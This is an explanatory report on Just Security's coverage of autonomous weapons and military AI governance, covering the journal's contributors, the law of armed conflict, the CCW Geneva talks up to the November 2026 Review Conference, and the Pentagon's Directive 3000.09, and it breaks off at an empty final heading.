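# Just Security's coverage of autonomous weapons and military AI governance

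## Just Security, its contributors and the terms of the debate

Just Security is an online law and policy journal based at New York University School of Law that publishes commentary on national security, human rights and the law of armed conflict. It has long covered autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Governments have not agreed on how to define these weapons or whether they need new law for them. They have argued over both questions in treaty talks in Geneva, voluntary declarations and United Nations resolutions, while the Pentagon has written its own policy. Many of the journal's contributors have taken part in these debates.

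The journal dates from 2013, according to Idealist's *Just Security* profile. Ryan Goodman, a law professor at the university, co-founded it and edits it with Tess Bridgeman. Goodman was special counsel to the Pentagon's general counsel in 2015 and 2016, and Bridgeman was deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council under President Obama, according to their Just Security biographies. Just Security's *Masthead* also lists an editorial director, a Washington senior editor, a legal editor, a junior fellow for emerging technology and AI, a large board of outside editors, and students.

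Just Security is based at the Reiss Center on Law and Security, a research centre within the law school. Both Just Security's *About Us* page and the Reiss Center's *Just Security* page call the journal editorially independent. This seems to mean that the journal decides what it publishes, since it and the centre otherwise overlap a good deal: Goodman co-directs the centre, Bridgeman is a senior fellow there, and the law school helps fund the journal, alongside Open Society Foundations, Craig Newmark Philanthropies and others. Authors write in a personal capacity, and the journal attributes their views to them alone.

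Just Security can publish an article much faster than an academic journal can. Its editors ask for a full draft that the author has not offered elsewhere and aim to reply within five business days, according to the *Submissions Style Guide*, last updated in September 2026. Most pieces are 1,200 to 2,500 words long, use hyperlinks instead of footnotes and put their conclusion first. Authors must write the text themselves, without AI, and must disclose any case, project or report in which they or their organisation had a part. The guide mentions editing and source-checking but not outside referees. The University of Reading's repository lists Michael Schmitt's *Regulating Autonomous Weapons Might Be Smarter Than Banning Them* (2015) as refereed, but this looks like a cataloguing error, because the piece ran in a Monday column that Just Security's editors took turns writing. The articles are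 best read as edited expert commentary, with evidence drawn from the documents they link to and from what their authors saw for themselves.

### The archive

There is no reliable count of the journal's work on autonomous weapons. The closest measure is the tag *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, which held 56 items in November 2026. The editors have applied it loosely, including to a podcast on how the world should regulate AI, an essay on whether AI can serve democracy, and a reflection on the twentieth anniversary of the September 11 attacks. The tag is also incomplete. The oldest title in its dated listing is from March 2015, but Paul Scharre's two-part guest post, *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, appeared the summer before. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Washington think tank where Scharre worked, dates its own copy to 9 July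 2014.

A separate AI archive lists articles from 2020 on by broad category. Weapons are a small part of it, alongside chip exports, elections, border surveillance and many other subjects. The site's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* category page held 111 articles in December 2025, so the 56 items under the weapons tag, some of them off topic, are a modest output for more than a decade.

In 2015 the contributors mostly argued over whether to ban autonomous weapons or regulate them. *US Needs to Stop Tiptoeing Around the “Killer Robots” Threat* (2015) called for a comprehensive ban before the weapons arrived, and Schmitt replied that summer that the states that fight wars were more likely to accept limits on where and how forces use them. From 2016 the typical article previewed or reported on a diplomatic meeting in Geneva, but the dated listing soon becomes sparse, with nothing from 2018, only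 a Pentagon speech and a weekly UN round-up from 2019, and one title from 2020, "An Enduring Impasse on Autonomous Weapons". Interest revived in 2023 and widened to the military use of AI in general. That year the journal covered the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and Brianna Rosen's *AI and the Future of Drone Warfare* (2023) discussed the Pentagon's plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. By 2026 much of the writing concerned Washington: bills in Congress on AI and civilian protection, the Pentagon's definitions, and the Defense Department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated a supply-chain risk. The journal also continued to cover the Geneva talks, which it previewed again in August 2026.

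### Who writes, and from where

Jessica Thibodeau, who served on the US delegation to the Geneva talks from 2022 to 2025, wrote that August preview. Thibodeau's *Expert Backgrounder* (2026) has the detail one would hope for from a former delegate. It explains how consensus forms late on the last night of a session, and how negotiators on one-year mandates used to drop whatever they had not yet agreed and lose much of their progress when the talks restarted. The same experience is a reason for some care on points where the United States had a stake. Thibodeau warns that a breakaway treaty process could fracture the law of armed conflict and cause trouble inside NATO, and concludes that attention should stay on the existing forum. That may well be right, but it also suits a government that opposes the treaty standard most other states want, and the article gives less space to the possible gains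 from leaving than to the costs. Thibodeau does disclose the delegation post at the start and states the case for a treaty fairly.

Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham write from the other side of the debate. Both work for Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, and their *Latin America and Caribbean Nations Rally Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023) reports on a conference in Costa Rica at which Docherty spoke. The article is useful for its detail on which states signed which text and how the wording changed, which campaigners know because they follow every meeting. But it judges each initiative by whether it leads towards a binding treaty, and so treats the American and Dutch declarations of the same month as failures even though they did not attempt this. It also quotes the campaign's praise for the conference and its criticism of the rival initiatives,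 so Docherty and Wareham are in effect citing their own side. The article does disclose the link between Human Rights Watch and the campaign. Docherty was still arguing for a treaty in Geneva in September 2026, one day after Thibodeau's preview came out, in a statement that Human Rights Watch (2026) published.

Neil Davison and Jonathan Horowitz work for a third kind of institution, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special standing in the law of armed conflict and long experience of what weapons do to civilians. In *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons Increases Risks to Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2021), they draw on both to criticize a US commission on AI for paying too little attention to unpredictability. They are also promoting their employer's proposals, which have since become firmer. In March 2021 they wrote of internationally agreed limits that might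 be new rules, policy standards or best practices. A later ICRC advocacy paper calls for legally binding rules, though it says the aim is not to ban every autonomous weapon. The 2021 article is therefore out of date as a source for the ICRC's position.

Academics such as Lena Trabucco do not speak for a delegation or campaign. Trabucco's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) condenses three articles from the journal *International Law Studies*. It argues that people control a weapon through many decisions, made by the engineers who choose its training data, the commanders who set its mission and the operators who watch it, and that the operator's power to stop an attack may be the weakest of these controls. Negotiators on either side could use this framework, but it is largely conceptual. The short version uses hypothetical cases where evidence from real systems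 would help, and the full reasoning is in the longer articles. Academics also come to the debate with published work behind them. Trabucco had earlier written *Beyond the Ban* with Kevin Jon Heller, comparing the ability of autonomous weapons and human soldiers to obey the law.

The editors also contribute. Rosen, now an executive editor, spent a decade in the US government and once ran the journal's AI initiative. She wrote on responsible military AI with Bridgeman in 2024. Most of these authors have worked for a government or for an organisation with a declared position, but their views vary widely, and the journal has published opposing answers to the same question within a few months.

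### Weapons that select targets

Most of the contributors start from roughly the same idea of an autonomous weapon, and Scharre gives the simplest test for it, which is who chooses the specific target. If a person does, the weapon is semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance. For example, a missile that steers itself to an enemy aircraft the pilot has picked out is semi-autonomous. The standard example of an autonomous weapon is the Israeli Harpy, an aircraft that circles over a wide area, searches for enemy radars and destroys those it finds. Whoever launches it knows the kind of target and the area, but has not chosen the particular radar. Scharre places supervised weapons between the two, because they pick their own targets while a person watches and can intervene.

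Scharre's test depends on who chooses the target, not on how intelligent the machine is. The Harpy counts as autonomous even though its technology is old and fairly simple. The same vehicle can also be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on its orders. Scharre gives the example of a drone that loses its radio link to enemy jamming. It is semi-autonomous if its orders are to go on and strike a fixed site that a person selected before launch, but autonomous if it may hunt for whatever targets turn up. A description of the hardware is therefore often not enough to classify a weapon. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) cites the Bullfrog, which the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026, as autonomous hardware already in the field. By JURIST's account, it detects and tracks drones and aims a gun at them automatically. If a marine still picks the drone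 and decides to fire, the Bullfrog is semi-autonomous by Scharre's test.

Davison and Horowitz point out that a user who does not choose the target does not know exactly where or when the strike will come, or who and what it will hit. Most of the legal argument starts from this uncertainty.

### The rules on attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon, and hardly anyone in the debate disputes this. Three IHL rules come up repeatedly.

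Distinction requires an attacker to aim only at combatants and military objectives, and forbids attacks that cannot distinguish these from civilians. Schmitt argues that a system that attacks any human being it detects in a city would be unlawful in itself, but one that recognises warships, in waters with no civilian vessels nearby, would not. In his view, lawfulness depends on the sensors, the munition and the surroundings, not on autonomy as such. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, similarly argues that critics who say autonomous weapons cannot meet the rule define the weapons too broadly and misread the rule. Trabucco raises a harder case than the warship example, in which unrepresentative training data leads a system to misidentify targets repeatedly, in a way its users may not notice.

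Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Suppose a commander sends a weapon to destroy a radar that threatens an air raid due within the hour. Because the radar is so valuable a target, the commander accepts some risk to a nearby farmhouse. If the weapon finds the radar three hours later, when the raid is over, the same risk may be excessive, but the weapon cannot detect that the target has lost its value. Schmitt, who is otherwise largely untroubled by the legal questions, considers this a real difficulty. He says it grows with the time since launch and the distance the weapon travels, unless the weapon is programmed to carry out only attacks with little or no expected civilian harm.

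The rule of precautions obliges an attacker to do what is feasible to spare civilians, such as checking the target or calling off an attack that has become unlawful. A commander also takes a precaution by confining a weapon to a stretch of open sea for thirty minutes, or by choosing the less harmful of two available weapons that would achieve much the same result. Schmitt uses the duty to choose the less harmful weapon to argue against a ban. If an autonomous weapon would kill fewer civilians than the alternative, the law already requires a commander who has one to use it, and a ban would take it away. The argument is sound, but it applies only when autonomous weapons are more accurate in the conditions of a particular attack, and Schmitt concedes that sometimes they will not be.

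These examples reflect a disagreement about what the rules govern. Schmitt thinks they are mainly about results, so each weapon should be compared with a human-operated one in the same setting. Davison and Horowitz hold that human beings must apply the rules by judging each attack in its context, and that an unpredictable weapon undermines those judgments even if its average record is good. Better sensors would largely satisfy Schmitt but would answer only part of the Red Cross objection. In practice the two positions are closer. Davison and Horowitz want strict limits on the types of weapon and the situations of use, and Schmitt's preferred alternative to a ban includes keeping autonomous weapons out of cities.

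### Software that recommends targets

A decision-support system informs decisions about strikes but does not carry them out. For example, it might search phone records and drone footage and list buildings that enemy fighters appear to be using, and an officer would then decide whether to strike. Because a person selects the target, this is not an autonomous weapon, even if the software suggested the target. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating the digital tools that Israel has used in Gaza, some of them based on AI, separately from the organization's research on autonomous weapons. Diplomacy has split along similar lines. The Geneva talks deal with weapons, while Thibodeau points to less formal efforts, such as REAIM, for software that generates targets or supports decisions.

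The rules on attack bind the officer in either case. Davison and Horowitz go further and see possible benefits in the software, noting that none of the limits the ICRC proposes would stop armies from using AI to help people make better decisions. How much the officer actually decides is less certain. Trabucco writes that a tendency to trust the machine, fatigue, too much information, and a pace that people struggle to match all weaken human oversight of autonomous weapons. An officer with a long list of suggested buildings and a minute for each would face most of the same pressures, even though the strike would still count as a human decision.

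## The Geneva talks on a treaty for autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The treaty restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. The meetings were informal for the first three years, and Chris Ford and Chris Jenks covered the last informal one for Just Security in April 2016. That December, at the Review Conference they hold about every five years, the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts to continue the work. Just Security headlined its report "Autonomous Weapons Discussion to Continue But Regulation Remains Unlikely", which is still a fair description ten years later.

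### How the Group works

All 128 parties may attend the Group, and 80 to 100 governments usually do, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. The Red Cross, academics and campaigners also take part. The Group works by consensus, so a single government can remove any sentence from the final report by objecting to it. This favours governments that are content with current law, since they get what they want if the Group agrees on nothing.

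Before 2024, the Group produced eleven guiding principles and a series of annual reports, none of them binding. In 2023, for example, it agreed that states should limit the types of targets these weapons attack and the duration and scope of their operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

In November 2023 the parties gave the Group a three-year term, from 2024 to 2026, to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). Elements are material that could later go into an instrument, which might be a treaty, a political declaration or a code of conduct. A government could therefore accept an element without accepting that it would ever be binding. In the August preview for Just Security, Thibodeau wrote that the Group was not negotiating a treaty, at least not yet.

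The Group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed a "rolling text" of elements in the second session of 2024 and revised it between sessions. In September 2025 Brazil told the Group, on behalf of 42 states, that the text was already a sufficient basis for negotiations, as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) recounts. A year later Türkiye was ready to accept the elements but put on record that they should not become a step towards a binding instrument. The Group's vague mandate probably helped the text get this far, because Türkiye would presumably have objected much earlier under a mandate to write a treaty.

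### Whether existing law is enough

In September 2020, five years after Schmitt's article, Dustin Lewis wrote in Just Security of "an enduring impasse". Supporters of a treaty say that IHL leaves gaps, while Russia, the United States and other states say that it suffices. The strength of that reply depends on which gap the supporters mean.

Opponents of a treaty can reply to Davison and Horowitz's argument from unpredictability that the law already forbids attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit. The rolling text lends this reply some support, since one of its main prohibitions covers weapons whose effects a user cannot anticipate and limit "as required by IHL", which adds little to existing law. But each army now decides for itself how much anticipation is enough, and Austria's delegation warned in September 2026 of a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". A treaty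 could narrow that range, but only if it were more detailed than the rolling text.

In den Bosch told Reuters, in a report that ThePrint carried, that supporters also see an accountability gap because IHL places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. Opponents can use the same fact to argue that the people who launch a weapon remain responsible for it. That argument works well when a commander launches recklessly, but less well when the engineers, the commander and the operator all acted reasonably and the weapon still hit a bus.

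Two further arguments are harder to answer by citing existing law. The first is that autonomous weapons make it easier to go to war. IHL doesn't address this because it governs how armies fight, not whether they start, though a weapons protocol might not help much either. The second concerns attacks on people. In a working paper for the Group's last session, the ICRC (2026) proposed to prohibit autonomous weapons that target human beings directly, and to limit the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. This would rule out attacking a farmhouse that soldiers are using. IHL permits attacks on both enemy soldiers and that farmhouse, so the proposal would outlaw uses of autonomous weapons that are now legal. A government that replies that existing law suffices is therefore arguing that the law should stay as it is, which it needs to defend on other grounds.

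In September 2026, Russia's delegate said there was no convincing argument for "preventive" restrictions on autonomous weapons and that the weapons could reduce the harm of war. Schmitt had made a more careful version of that point in 2015.

In their article on the Latin American and Caribbean states, Docherty and Wareham add the political argument that a whole region had come out for binding rules and others might follow. One objection is that IHL already binds the states that build these weapons, while a new treaty would bind only those that joined. That is some reason to doubt what a treaty could achieve without the major powers, but it doesn't show that the present rules are good enough.

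### Describing the weapon

Treaties usually define a weapon before they restrict it. Thibodeau explains that this is difficult for autonomous weapons because they are a set of capabilities, not a specific object like a landmine. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), dated 18 December, describes a combination of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if the operator set the parameters of the target, or if someone uses it only to injure people or damage objects. The GGE can still exclude some types of system later.

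In den Bosch explained the final wording on the last afternoon of the September 2026 session, in a meeting that the United Nations transcribed automatically. The words "is capable of" apply to the whole description, so whether a system fits it depends on what the system can do, not on its designer's purpose or its main function. The December draft already leaned towards this approach, but some delegations had proposed wording based on purpose, which the Group did not adopt. That wording might have let a government argue that an air-defence gun fell outside the rules because its autonomous mode was secondary.

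The chair also explained the phrase "specific group of targets". If the people planning an attack pick out a particular enemy formation, that is a specific group, and a weapon sent against it seems to fall outside the description. If the planners name only a class, such as any tank in the area, and the weapon finds the individual tanks, the weapon fits the description. This is close to Scharre's test, but it is open to dispute, since an army could call a large and scattered force a single formation.

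The United States called this description one of the Group's two main advances, and the ICRC (2026) had urged states not to weaken the July version. Agreement on it after ten years was an achievement, although Türkiye stressed that the paragraph was only descriptive and could change later.

### Human judgment and control

Most states wanted to require "meaningful human control". The United States and others objected that the phrase means different things to different governments, and the rolling text did without it. The December draft called instead for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and listed measures to ensure it:

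- a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics;
- limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- no significant change by the system to its own mission parameters without human intervention;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a self-destruct mechanism;
- a defined perimeter, and use against military objects only.

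By August, according to Thibodeau, the draft also made explicit that none of this meant constant, direct control.

The Group kept the general requirement in September, but the American and Turkish delegates both spoke of "control and human judgment". In that order, "human" applies only to "judgment", whereas in the December wording it could apply to both nouns, though the change may be a matter of style.

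More was cut from the practical measures. A week after the session, at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties, France said the report lacked, among other things, legal reviews of modified systems and limits on a system's power to change its mission parameters. Both had been in the December draft. Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations, which had also been in that draft, and of guidance on how to apply human control in practice.

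Tan (2026) summarizes a Washington Post article on the deletions for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. According to the summary, American and Russian diplomats pushed for the deletions on the last day, in a closed meeting with the UN's cameras off. Each side brought about ten lawyers, and small delegations could not keep up with the changes. The deleted provisions included human review of targets that an AI system had identified, and requirements that weapons work predictably and reliably. The words "predictable" and "reliable" are not in the December draft, so some of the deletions must have removed text added during 2026.

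The Post relied on documents and three unnamed people, but public statements support the outline of its account. The following week, Austria complained that paragraphs had been deleted and that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that Belgium had warned in March against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concludes that the report fell short of the progress made over three years but was enough to start negotiating from, which seems reasonable.

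### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Review Conference, which opened on 16 November, had to decide whether to start negotiations. At the preparatory meeting, Austria and South Africa had asked for a mandate to negotiate, while Russia wanted the Group to remain a forum for discussion. The United States did not commit to either position. It asked for several years, more sessions and expert subgroups, "regardless of the words of a future mandate".

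A clear majority favoured binding rules, though the counts vary. Stop Killer Robots' mid-week headline was *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The Guardian put the number at more than 100, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to finish a treaty within a year. A rival proposal with wider support allowed until 2028.

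Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes how Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. By Thursday evening, delegations had put all the operative parts of the 2028 proposal in square brackets to show they had not agreed on them. "Consider and formulate" was an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" to "protocol".

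On Friday afternoon a draft for a "framework protocol" appeared, which puzzled delegates because the CCW is itself a framework with protocols attached. Overnight this became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then an instrument without that presumption. At about two in the morning the text was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

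States therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) says they have two years to suggest rules, which could be binding or optional. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report.

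Accounts differ on who was to blame. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, says Russia blocked formal negotiations, and the Guardian's report also centres on Russian objections. Løvold's headline blames the United States as well, and the Associated Press quotes activists who accuse both. Some caution is in order because the decisive meeting was closed and Løvold writes for a newsletter of Lex International, a group that campaigns on this issue.

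The accounts fit together fairly well if one separates the stages of the talks. Løvold describes Russia and the United States gradually weakening the text earlier in the week, much as the Post described them doing in September, but names only Russia as refusing the two o'clock draft. That refusal also matches what Russia's delegate had said publicly in September. There is reasonably good evidence that the United States helped weaken the text, but not that it would have vetoed the word "negotiate" on its own. Because Russia refused, the United States never had to reveal whether it would.

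The new mandate is a little stronger than the campaigners acknowledge. The Group previously had to list elements of an instrument, and now states are to write the instrument itself. In UN usage, "elaborate" can also refer to drafting a binding treaty. The General Assembly used the word in resolution 74/247 of 2019, proposed by Russia, to set up the committee that drafted the UN cybercrime convention. But the goal of that resolution was explicitly a convention, which is more definite than anything in the November mandate. Any one of 128 governments can still keep the result non-binding or prevent a result.

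### Ways round the veto

In August Thibodeau predicted that, without progress towards negotiating new rules, states that wanted a treaty would probably look for another forum, and the Group would end or lose many of its participants. The September report was some progress, but November brought very little, and it is too early to know whether the prediction was right. Løvold concludes that serious states must go elsewhere. Governments had been more hesitant. South Africa wanted negotiations but cautioned in September against moving them out of the CCW, and South Korea and India warned against splitting the work between forums. The new mandate also gives undecided governments a reason to wait until 2028.

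One route stays inside the CCW. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties, and at least 18, can require a conference to negotiate a new protocol. Thibodeau thought that a majority probably existed already, and Panama suggested exploring the idea in September. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, one more than the 65 needed for a majority of the 128 parties. Some of them may not be ready to force a conference on Russia and the United States. Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt a protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", which states adopted by consensus in 1980, so a majority could start the negotiation but might not be able to adopt a protocol over objections.

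The UN General Assembly can decide by vote, so no single state can block a decision. It adopted the Arms Trade Treaty this way in April 2013, days after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked the text at a conference that required consensus. So far, though, the Assembly has supported the Geneva talks instead of replacing them. In resolution 80/57, it called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

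The third route is a treaty that willing states negotiate among themselves. *Cluster Munition Convention Offers Roadmap for New Autonomous Weapons Treaty* argues for this model. Just Security published it on 30 May 2023, fifteen years to the day after states adopted the cluster munitions treaty in Dublin. The parallel is close in one respect. After a CCW Review Conference failed in 2006 to agree on negotiating a ban on cluster munitions, Norway invited willing governments to Oslo in February 2007, and they had a treaty fifteen months later.

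But those governments were banning a physical object that they could define, count and destroy. An autonomous weapon may differ from a permitted one only in its software or its orders, so outsiders would find compliance much harder to check. The United States, Russia and China also stayed out of the cluster munitions treaty, and in July 2023, weeks after the article appeared, Washington began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could still bind its members, put pressure on other states and settle some definitions. Thibodeau's worry about NATO would then become practical, because allies inside and outside the treaty would have to plan operations together under different rules.

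## Human control and the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons

Most governments in Geneva want people to keep "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, while the United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Article 36, a British disarmament group, began promoting the first phrase in 2013, and by March 2015 Just Security had run an article on how to define it. The American phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which dates from November 2012.

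The two standards often lead to the same result. An operator who studies a video feed and approves each strike meets both. They differ for a weapon like the Harpy, which searches for radars long after launch. A commander who has thought carefully about the search area, the radars likely to be there and the danger to civilians has exercised judgment over the use of force, and that may be enough for the Pentagon. Someone who insists on control would also want to know what the commander can still do an hour after launch. The American standard is mainly a rule about design, requiring that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise judgment. A separate clause requires those people to act with care and within the law of war.

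The American phrase is no more precise than "meaningful human control," which critics call too vague to be law, and its vagueness is partly deliberate. Noah Tan's Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites a 2016 US statement to the United Nations that the right level of judgment changes with the setting. American allies have added their own variants. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists "appropriate human oversight" for Britain and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" for NATO.

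"Meaningful human control" doesn't specify whose control matters or at what point, whereas a commander who applies the proportionality rule at least knows which decision it governs. Vagueness alone is a weak objection, because IHL already depends on words like "excessive" and "feasible" that no treaty defines precisely.

### Designers, commanders and operators

Trabucco tries to answer both questions by dividing control among designers, commanders and operators. Trabucco also argues that lawyers should be involved from the start of the design process. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, from which the campaign group took its name, requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. According to Trabucco, nobody can do this for an AI-enabled weapon without examining how engineers built it. The United States has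 not joined that protocol, but the Pentagon's directive also requires legal reviews.

Commanders need to know how the weapon fails, but they don't need to know how to code, just as nobody expects them to understand the physics of bullets. Because the operator's control may be the weakest, Trabucco wants states to fix problems at the earlier stages instead of counting on the operator to intervene at the last second.

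This is more useful than another argument about adjectives because it lets negotiators specify who makes which judgment and when. But every weapon has designers and someone who orders its use, so every weapon is under some human control in this sense. Trabucco doesn't set a minimum level of control and leaves open how to put "meaningful" control into practice.

Responsibility could also be divided among too many people. "No single actor bears all responsibility," Trabucco writes. That accurately describes how these weapons work, but it is little help after one kills the wrong people. Criminal law mostly punishes those who intended a harm or knowingly ran a serious risk of it, so engineers, a commander and an operator who all acted reasonably may not be criminally liable. The state is still responsible for what its forces do, whichever of them made the mistake. Sarah Wilbanks and John Ramming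 Chappell make a similar point in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), also for Just Security, though they expect AI to make individual fault harder to establish.

In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official gave a simpler answer, that responsibility rests with the human operator and the chain of command, never with the software. But this puts the operator first, who on Trabucco's account may have been least able to prevent the harm. A better solution is to name the responsible person in advance, as a bill from Senator Adam Schiff would do by making a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. An army could then divide control among many people and still know who is accountable for the result. Trabucco's framework is compatible with such a rule but doesn't include one.

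### What the directive requires

The current version is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved that January. Like Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, it classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Weapons that can select their own targets are autonomous, including operator-supervised weapons, which an operator can stop before they do unacceptable damage.

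The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon referred to a "human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists recorded at the time. The 2023 text has only "operator", which changes little because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval before formal development and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it at both stages. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it at the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. These officials have to verify that the weapon allows appropriate human judgment, that it can finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and that lawyers have reviewed it. If the military later substantially changes the algorithms, targets or setting,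 the weapon may need a new review.

Four kinds of weapon skip this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided they select objects and not people as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, with the same proviso;
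- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles fits the second exemption. The Marines' Bullfrog would probably fit too if the Marines let it fire automatically, under human supervision, at drones attacking their base. For everything else, the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

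The directive's testing rules apply even to exempt weapons. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, retest it after software changes, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram any AI in it. NOTUS reports that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI, which is fair if it means detailed procedures, but the directive does set general requirements.

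The directive sets no specific pass mark for tests. They must give "sufficient confidence", and the glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill is more exact. According to Wilbanks and Chappell, it would forbid autonomous weapons to use lethal force without appropriate human judgment, and let the defense secretary waive this only for a system that makes no more errors than trained human operators. The bill still leaves questions open, such as which errors count and how difficult the conditions of the comparison should be.

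### The tanks that scatter

Tan uses an example to examine the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover.

At launch, a person has clearly selected the target, since the directive lists "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a specific target group. This remains true in flight, even if the drones track the tanks, rank them and time their own attacks, because the directive allows semi-autonomous weapons to do all of this once an operator has chosen the group.

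The difficulty begins when the formation breaks up. If the drones or another aircraft have kept every tank in view, these are still the tanks the commander chose, and we can reasonably say that a person selected them. But if the drones lost sight of the tanks and one drone then detects a tank under some trees, it has to infer that this tank came from the formation.

The directive allows some inference. It counts some missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous, if their users follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen targets. By analogy, the swarm might remain semi-autonomous if reconnaissance had shown no other tanks for miles around. The argument would be much weaker if a second enemy unit was sheltering in the same woods.

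Finally, if the drones attack any tank they find in the search area, the software is selecting the targets. The directive's glossary expressly excludes a general class of targets, such as a particular model of tank, so Tan didn't need to infer from the directive's examples that a category like "any armored vehicle" might be too broad. Drawing a boundary on the map doesn't select the targets either, because it limits where the drones search without picking out any tank.

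Tan considers it uncertain whether the swarm may go on to search for individual tanks, but the directive gives somewhat more guidance than that. A weapon that can't complete its attack as the commander intended must break off or get further input from an operator, and if the enemy is jamming the radio, it can only break off. The commander could have ordered the swarm from the start to hunt for any tank, but that would be using it as an autonomous weapon, which requires senior approval. The gap in the directive is that it doesn't specify how sure the software must be that it has found one of the original tanks.

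Trabucco's three stages cover different decisions in the same attack. The engineers chose how the drones recognise a tank they have detected before, what confidence level they require, and what they do when a formation disappears. The commander decided that a twenty-minute-old sighting was recent enough, set the search area, and may have given orders for what to do if the tanks scattered. The operator may be watching thirty drones at once over a poor connection. If a drone hits the wrong tank, the engineers' default setting and the commander's orders will usually explain more than anything the operator did.

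The two approaches can therefore conflict. When the drones attack any tank in the area, no person has selected the target, so the weapon is autonomous under the directive. On Trabucco's account, people still exercised judgment when they designed the software and set the mission limits, and that judgment may have been good. The directive's test is better for deciding which weapons need extra scrutiny, while Trabucco's is a better guide to what reviewers should examine.

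Tan also finds it unclear whether the commander who approved the first target would be responsible if the drones' later attacks broke the law of war. Much would depend on what the commander knew. A commander who learned in training that the drones start hunting when a formation scatters, and still launched them near a village, chose to run that risk. If nobody had explained this behaviour, more of the fault lies with the people who designed, tested and supplied the drones.

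### Whether the directive allows offensive autonomous weapons

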